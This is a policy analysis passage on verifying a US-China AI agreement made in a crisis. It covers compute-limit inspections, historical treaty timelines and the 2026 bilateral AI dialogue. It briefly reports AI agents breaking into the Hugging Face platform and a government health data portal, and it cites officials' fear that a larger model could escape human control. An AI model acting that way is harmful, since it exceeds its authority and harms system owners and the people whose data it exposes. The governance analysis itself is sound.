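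Simple rules are also easier to check. IFP thinks a reliable international agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or the shutdown of data centres. Inspectors can tell whether a building is switched off without knowing anything about the models inside. The devices that are difficult to build are for agreements that forbid some AI work but let most of it continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances and restrict the scale of training while keeping current, safe AI applications available. They consider verification a key part of the agreement because the parties would not trust each other. Checking a limit on the size of training runs should take less technology than checking what every model is used for, but inspectors would still have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted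 inference.

More money would shorten some of the work. A field of 50 people could grow several times over in a year, and different teams could build taps, sensors and trusted computers at the same time. But some steps have to happen in order. Red teams can't attack a complete system until somebody has built one, and factories shouldn't make thousands of copies until the system has survived those attacks.

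AI might speed up the engineering. IFP cites Anthropic research in which the company's models did better than people given the same amount of time on a task about making AI training faster. Similar systems could help write and test verification software, though they could do less to speed up chip factories, building work or negotiations over access. They would also speed up the AI development that an agreement was meant to limit, so if verification were ready a year earlier, the danger might also arrive a year earlier.

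## What could be checked, and when, after an AI agreement reached in a crisis

A common argument for preparing early is that a shock, such as a disaster caused by an AI system, makes rivals willing to accept limits they would normally refuse, but only for a time. If the more advanced ways of checking computation take one to five years to build, governments that start work only after a crisis may lose interest in a deal before the equipment is ready. If neither side can check the deal by then, it may collapse, or cautious officials may persuade their leaders not to sign it. A small group around each leader would have to choose within days, and could use only methods that already existed.

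### How long the willingness lasts

The months after the Cuban Missile Crisis fit this argument fairly well. Khrushchev offered Kennedy a few inspections on 19 December 1962 and refused to allow any on 15 July 1963, 208 days later. The INF Treaty's inspectors reached their first sites 206 days after it was signed, so a new inspectorate that took as long would have been ready just as the offer ended. But both governments still wanted an agreement that July, and they signed a narrower test ban without inspections.

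In other cases, governments have been willing to accept verification for much shorter or longer periods. Iran ended its 2025 agreement with the IAEA on resuming inspections after 72 days. Gorbachev accepted foreign monitors for years, and no single shock explains why. A shock can also make a government less willing, as the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites did.

AI incidents in 2026 were a mild test of what a crisis might lead governments to agree to. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. By late September the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but they had not agreed to any limits. A much worse incident might lead to a stronger agreement, though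 nobody can say how much stronger.

An invented example shows why the length of the window matters. If the willingness to make and keep a deal had a 10 per cent chance of ending each month, it would have a 49 per cent chance of lasting the 206 days that INF Treaty inspections took to start, and a 28 per cent chance of lasting the 370 days that New START inspections took. If signing the deal reduced the monthly risk to 2 per cent, those chances would rise to 87 and 78 per cent. Whether signing protects a deal can therefore matter more than whether inspections start a few months sooner or later.

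### Whether a signed deal can outlast the mood

Several agreements have outlasted the mood that produced them. The 1963 test ban is still in force. The Soviet Union appears to have observed the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests from 1976, although the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. Russia suspended its participation in New START but said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

Verification has not always been enough to save a deal. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran while IAEA inspectors were still monitoring it. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted for decades without inspectors, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a large scale.

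The deals that lasted without much checking were mostly easy to obey. Both nuclear powers could continue testing underground after 1963, and both had finished their largest tests before the 150-kiloton limit took effect. A limit on training runs would probably be harder to obey. Companies would have expensive chips they could not fully use, and each government would worry that the other was gaining a lead. War on the Rocks points out that if a large enough lead in AI would last, the leading country would have little reason to accept any monitoring.

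Fear could make an AI limit easier to obey, because a government that thinks a larger model might escape its control has a reason not to build one, regardless of what its rival does. But that reason would weaken as officials became less frightened or engineers claimed to have solved the problem. An unverified limit on training therefore seems less likely to last than the unverified limit on nuclear tests was.

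A crisis that comes before adequate verification methods exist may lead to a weak agreement more often than to none. When governments could not agree on how to check a complete nuclear test ban, they signed a partial one.

### The American-Chinese dialogue

The dialogue the United States and China announced in September 2026 shows how much the two governments were willing to do without a major disaster. Trump and Xi had discussed AI guardrails in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The first formal AI dialogue took place in the United States in September, while Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the dialogue.

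On 25 September the White House announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither defines "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer on each side.

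Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described plans for the November round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would try to define serious risks and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

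Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

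Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be extremely hard to check because an outsider cannot tell from a missile launch whether a person or a program decided to fire.

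The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue. It is unclear whether that round took place. The Moscow-Washington hotline carried its first test messages 71 days after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up. To match that, the AI channel would have to be working by 5 December.

The politics around the talks remain unstable. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changes in Washington politics will test the improvement in relations. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* forecasts more tension before the trade truce's January deadline.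 Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Both were judging the present relationship, which a disaster could change. If one happened now, the two governments would have a dialogue and a promised telephone line to build on, but no agreed limits or inspection rules.

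### A limit on training runs, from day 0

Suppose that, after a serious AI accident, the American and Chinese presidents announce that neither country will allow a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Like Iran's interim nuclear deal, this is a political commitment, so no legislature has to approve it first. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 50,000 chips would reach the limit in 58 days, and 100,000 would reach it in 29.

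The table compares two versions of this deal. In the unprepared version, the governments start with what they had at the end of November 2026. In the prepared version, they have spent three years getting ready. By then, both countries require companies to report their chips, officials have agreed on a draft text, and each side has a few hundred trained inspectors who have made trial visits. Engineers from both countries have tested and stockpiled network taps and the secure computers that go with them. The dates are rough judgements based on earlier treaties and published estimates, and they assume that both governments keep cooperating.

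| Date | Unprepared: what each side could know | Unprepared: what it would take on trust | Prepared: what each side could know | Prepared: what it would take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 10 | Where most of the largest sites are, and roughly how much power they use | Chip numbers and all computing | The same, plus the other side's full declaration | Whether the declaration is true, and nearly all computing |
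| Day 90 | Incomplete declarations and chip counts at a few sites | Most chip numbers and nearly all computing | Chip counts at all the largest declared sites, and checks on computing at some | Computing at the other sites, and hidden chips |
| Year 1 | Chip counts at most large declared sites, with some power records and interviews | Most computing, and hidden chips | Sampled checks on computing at most large declared sites | Small hidden sites, and any exempt military work |
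| Year 4 | Sampled checks at the largest declared sites | Computing elsewhere, and small hidden sites | Checks on more kinds of work, with years of data on normal faults | Hidden groups of a few hundred chips |

On day 10, the unprepared governments would depend on satellites and intelligence. American officials would have records of the Nvidia chips they had licensed for sale to China. But Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China built up its own supply, so those records may cover a shrinking share of Chinese computing. Chinese analysts could learn a good deal about American sites from company announcements and planning documents. Neither side could tell what a busy data centre was computing.

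Prepared governments could exchange declarations on the first day and compare them with satellite images. They probably still couldn't have inspectors in place by day 10, since even experienced teams took 17 days to reach Syria and 19 to return to Iraq.

The most dangerous period would come soon after that. A forbidden run started on day 0 at a data centre with 100,000 chips would finish on day 29. In 1991 the first inspectors reached Iraq on day 42, so unprepared governments would probably not have visited the site before the run finished. Prepared inspectors might have arrived in time, but counting the chips would not show what they were computing. If taps had recorded the site's traffic from the start, inspectors could discover the violation afterwards. They could not reliably undo it, because a finished model is a set of files and nobody could confirm that the violator had deleted every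 copy.

By day 90, trained inspectors with agreed procedures could plausibly have counted the chips at every large declared site. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had checked 161 missile sites by the 89th day after it entered into force. Engineers might also have installed taps at some of the data centres, if installation takes weeks or months, as estimated. Early readings would produce many false alarms.

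Unprepared governments could borrow specialists, as the UN did for its first chemical inspections in Iraq, and make a few visits by day 90. But their companies would be reporting chips under rushed rules, and officials would still be arguing about which rooms inspectors could enter. Most declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention were late even though governments had years to prepare them.

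After a year, the unprepared governments should have caught up on counting chips. They could also check some computing with cruder methods, such as interviewing engineers or restricting the links between groups of chips. These methods might detect or prevent a large forbidden run at a declared site, but only if companies accepted slower networks and gave inspectors wide access. Prepared governments could get similar or better evidence with less disruption.

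By year 4 the gap would be smaller. Frightened governments would probably spend far more on verification than anyone does today, and the Oxford-led estimate of a few years, or five, assumes a serious effort. The unprepared side might therefore have sampled checks at the largest sites. Preparation would matter most in the first year or two, when willingness is most likely to be fading.

The United States could do some of this preparation without China's help, such as passing a reporting law, training inspectors or drafting a text. But Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a tap that only Americans had tested. If one side prepared alone, the two would still have to spend much of the first year agreeing on equipment.

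Computing in other countries would be another problem, because Chinese organisations can rent chips in foreign data centres, a practice the new American rules target. War on the Rocks notes that a real agreement would need cooperation from other states that host chips and cloud services. Without it, each side would have to trust that the other was not doing forbidden training abroad.

### How a compute limit ages

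Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. A fixed limit therefore allows more capable models each year. If better algorithms divide the compute needed by a factor *r* each year, then matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP on day 0 takes, after *t* years:

10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ FLOP

An estimate from 2024 put *r* at about three. The current rate is uncertain and may differ between tasks, so the table also shows results for assumed values of two and ten. The table gives the compute needed to match the original model, as a share of the amount needed on day 0.

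| Time since signature | Factor of 2 a year | Factor of 3 a year | Factor of 10 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 206 days (first INF inspection) | 68% | 54% | 27% |
| 370 days (first New START inspection) | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 4 years | 6% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 1,600 days (first chemical weapons inspection) | 5% | 0.8% | 0.004% |

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a limit on training compute would weaken considerably before inspections began. After a wait as long as New START's, a developer could match a model the limit had originally ruled out with about a third of the permitted compute. After a wait as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention's, it would need less than 1 per cent.

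Hidden sites would also become harder to find. On day 0, matching a model at the limit within 90 days would take about 32,000 chips and roughly 48 megawatts, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Four years later it would take about 400 chips and 0.6 megawatts, about as much power as a large office building uses. With newer chips, even fewer would be needed. Satellites might find the larger site but would have little chance of finding the smaller one.

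The calculation assumes that progress continues at a steady rate, that the savings apply to the largest models as much as to small ones, and that both countries learn of the improvements at about the same time. A limit might slow progress, since researchers need large experiments to test some ideas. But companies that could not use more chips would have a stronger reason to improve their algorithms. The calculation also leaves out the extra computing that a finished model uses to work on a hard problem, which can make it more capable without a larger training run.

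A fixed limit on training compute may still do some good, even as algorithms improve. Suppose that without a deal the largest training runs would grow fourfold each year while algorithms became three times as efficient. Effective compute, the amount the original algorithms would need to match the best model, would then grow twelvefold a year. With the limit in place, it would grow threefold, because only the algorithms would be improving. The agreement would slow development, but AI could still advance past the level that had alarmed the two governments.

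To do that, they would have to lower the limit regularly. They could agree in advance to divide it by three each year unless both chose a different figure. Otherwise they would have to negotiate each reduction, perhaps after the fear had passed. The nuclear compromise proposed in the 1980s would have lowered the test limit only as monitoring improved, but an AI limit would have to fall even if monitoring did not keep up. Each reduction would also bring smaller developers under the rules and give inspectors more sites to check.

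### What governments could agree in the first weeks

A short freeze on large training runs could be easier to check than a permanent limit if it included switching off an agreed list of clusters. A site with 100,000 chips running at full load needs about 150 megawatts, so satellites and power records could help confirm that it was off. Inspectors could also count the chips while they were idle. But a complete shutdown would be expensive, because many data centres serve customers as well as training models, and it would not reveal a hidden cluster.

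The freeze could last 90 days and be renewed only if each side had met deadlines such as declaring its sites by day 30 and admitting the first inspectors by day 60. Each side would then risk losing at most three months of training at a time. An open-ended freeze without checks would be riskier. The nuclear testing moratorium that began in 1958 ended when the Soviet Union gave two days' notice that it would resume testing.

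War on the Rocks describes a narrower agreement, under which the two countries could continue large training runs if they declared them in advance and accepted monitoring. A joint technical body would compare the declarations with records of chip use and could ask to visit a site if something looked wrong. The agreement would give each government warning of what the other was building. It would be easier to accept than a cap because neither side would have to stop, but it would do little for governments that thought the next large model was itself the danger.

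Incident notification would need even less agreement, but it would still take some preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the channel. The channel could later carry declarations and inspection notices, as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers did under New START. But it cannot verify a limit, because the absence of a notice could mean either that no incident had happened or that someone was hiding one.

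The American half of this system is developing slowly. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, citing Reuters, reports that signatories of the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor, and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for internal controls. The safety teams could later help prepare a declaration, but their present job is to monitor the safety of their own companies' models, and they do not report to a foreign government.

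The governments should also exchange data when they announce a deal. The Threshold Test Ban delayed its data exchange until ratification. For AI, the useful data would include lists of sites and chips. Each side could also run a known training task while the other measured its power use and network traffic, much as the United States and the Soviet Union measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. These measurements would help analysts correct errors in their estimates before they accused anyone of cheating.

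At the same time, both governments could order companies to preserve logs from day 0 and give the other side hashes of them. The logs might be false to begin with, but companies could not secretly alter them later. Once better tools were available, inspectors could use the logs to examine the first months of the agreement. In North Korea and Iraq, inspectors spent years trying to reconstruct events for which the evidence had been destroyed.

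Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, recommends drafting agreements before a crisis. It cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which reduced the use of a group of powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. Chatham House thinks an AI draft would be equally useful only if states settled its main obligations, language and methods of implementation in advance. They should also write it in separate parts, so that leaders could choose the ones that suited the crisis.

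The Kigali Amendment had the advantage of changing an existing treaty with established institutions. An AI agreement drafted before a crisis would need new institutions or a role for an existing body. The draft could also become outdated before anyone used it, especially if it contained a fixed compute limit. Even so, officials who had already argued about definitions and access would not have to begin those arguments during the emergency.

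### How much preparation can achieve

The strongest reason to think preparation decides the outcome is that officials in a crisis can choose only from what is available. Chatham House finds that crises tend to activate existing governance mechanisms rather than create new ones. The 1963 and 1974 test bans support this, since only the first had monitoring methods ready when governments signed it.

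Others think politics decides the outcome and the verification tools follow, and there is good evidence for this view too. Once Washington and Moscow both wanted to verify the Threshold Test Ban, it took them only a little over three years. Iraq kept inspectors out from December 1998 until November 2002, although the UN had trained a new team by then, and in 2026 Iran kept inspectors out of most of its declared sites. Even an excellent monitoring system would have been of little use in September 2026, because the United States and China had not agreed to limit anything.

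These views conflict less once a government has to decide what to do this year. Officials can prepare for an agreement even though nobody can schedule the political will for one. Preparation can save months if the will comes. If it never does, the money would be wasted, but the sum would be small compared with the cost of the data centres. It makes sense to start with what governments would need in the first 90 days, such as reporting laws, inspectors, site procedures and simple taps. Work on specialised chips will take longer and could expand after a deal, when there would be more money for it, but some of it has to start earlier because factories and testing would still take time.

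Optimists also point out that large data centres are easier to find and count than mobile missiles, which can be driven into a forest. Data centres stay in one place, use a great deal of power and depend on chips from a few suppliers. This advantage is much smaller for a limit on training, because inspectors would have to judge what the chips are being used for, whereas missile treaties mostly involve counting objects. The same chips can run a legal service in the morning and a forbidden training job in the afternoon. An article in War on the Rocks describes large computing clusters as harder to verify than missile silos, which are easy to distinguish from other buildings, but easier than biological laboratories, where forbidden and permitted work look alike.

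Better tools may not stop checks from exposing secrets either. The article draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access needed to check a rival can also expose its weaknesses. Even simple pass or fail reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this information with satellite images and hiring data, and could store it to analyse years later with better AI.

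The article's remedy is to let the inspected side confirm what the system has collected, kept and passed on. That would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a government cannot know what future software will infer from data it has already handed over. Delaying reports and combining figures from many sites would reveal less but also slow detection. A government frightened by a recent disaster might accept the exposure and then regret it once it felt safer, which is another reason a deal made in a crisis could be fragile.

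Some people would reject limits even if inspectors could check them perfectly. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. A limit would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, and the leading country would lose more than the one behind. If the danger proved small, both countries would have given up the benefits for nothing.

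Verification cannot answer this objection, because it can only show whether the parties are complying. How much the objection matters depends on how dangerous the next models would be and how long the limit would last. It is weaker against a 90-day freeze than against a limit with no end date, since the parties could let the freeze expire if the danger turned out to be smaller than they feared. A verified freeze would also give them time to assess the danger without either wondering whether the other was still training.
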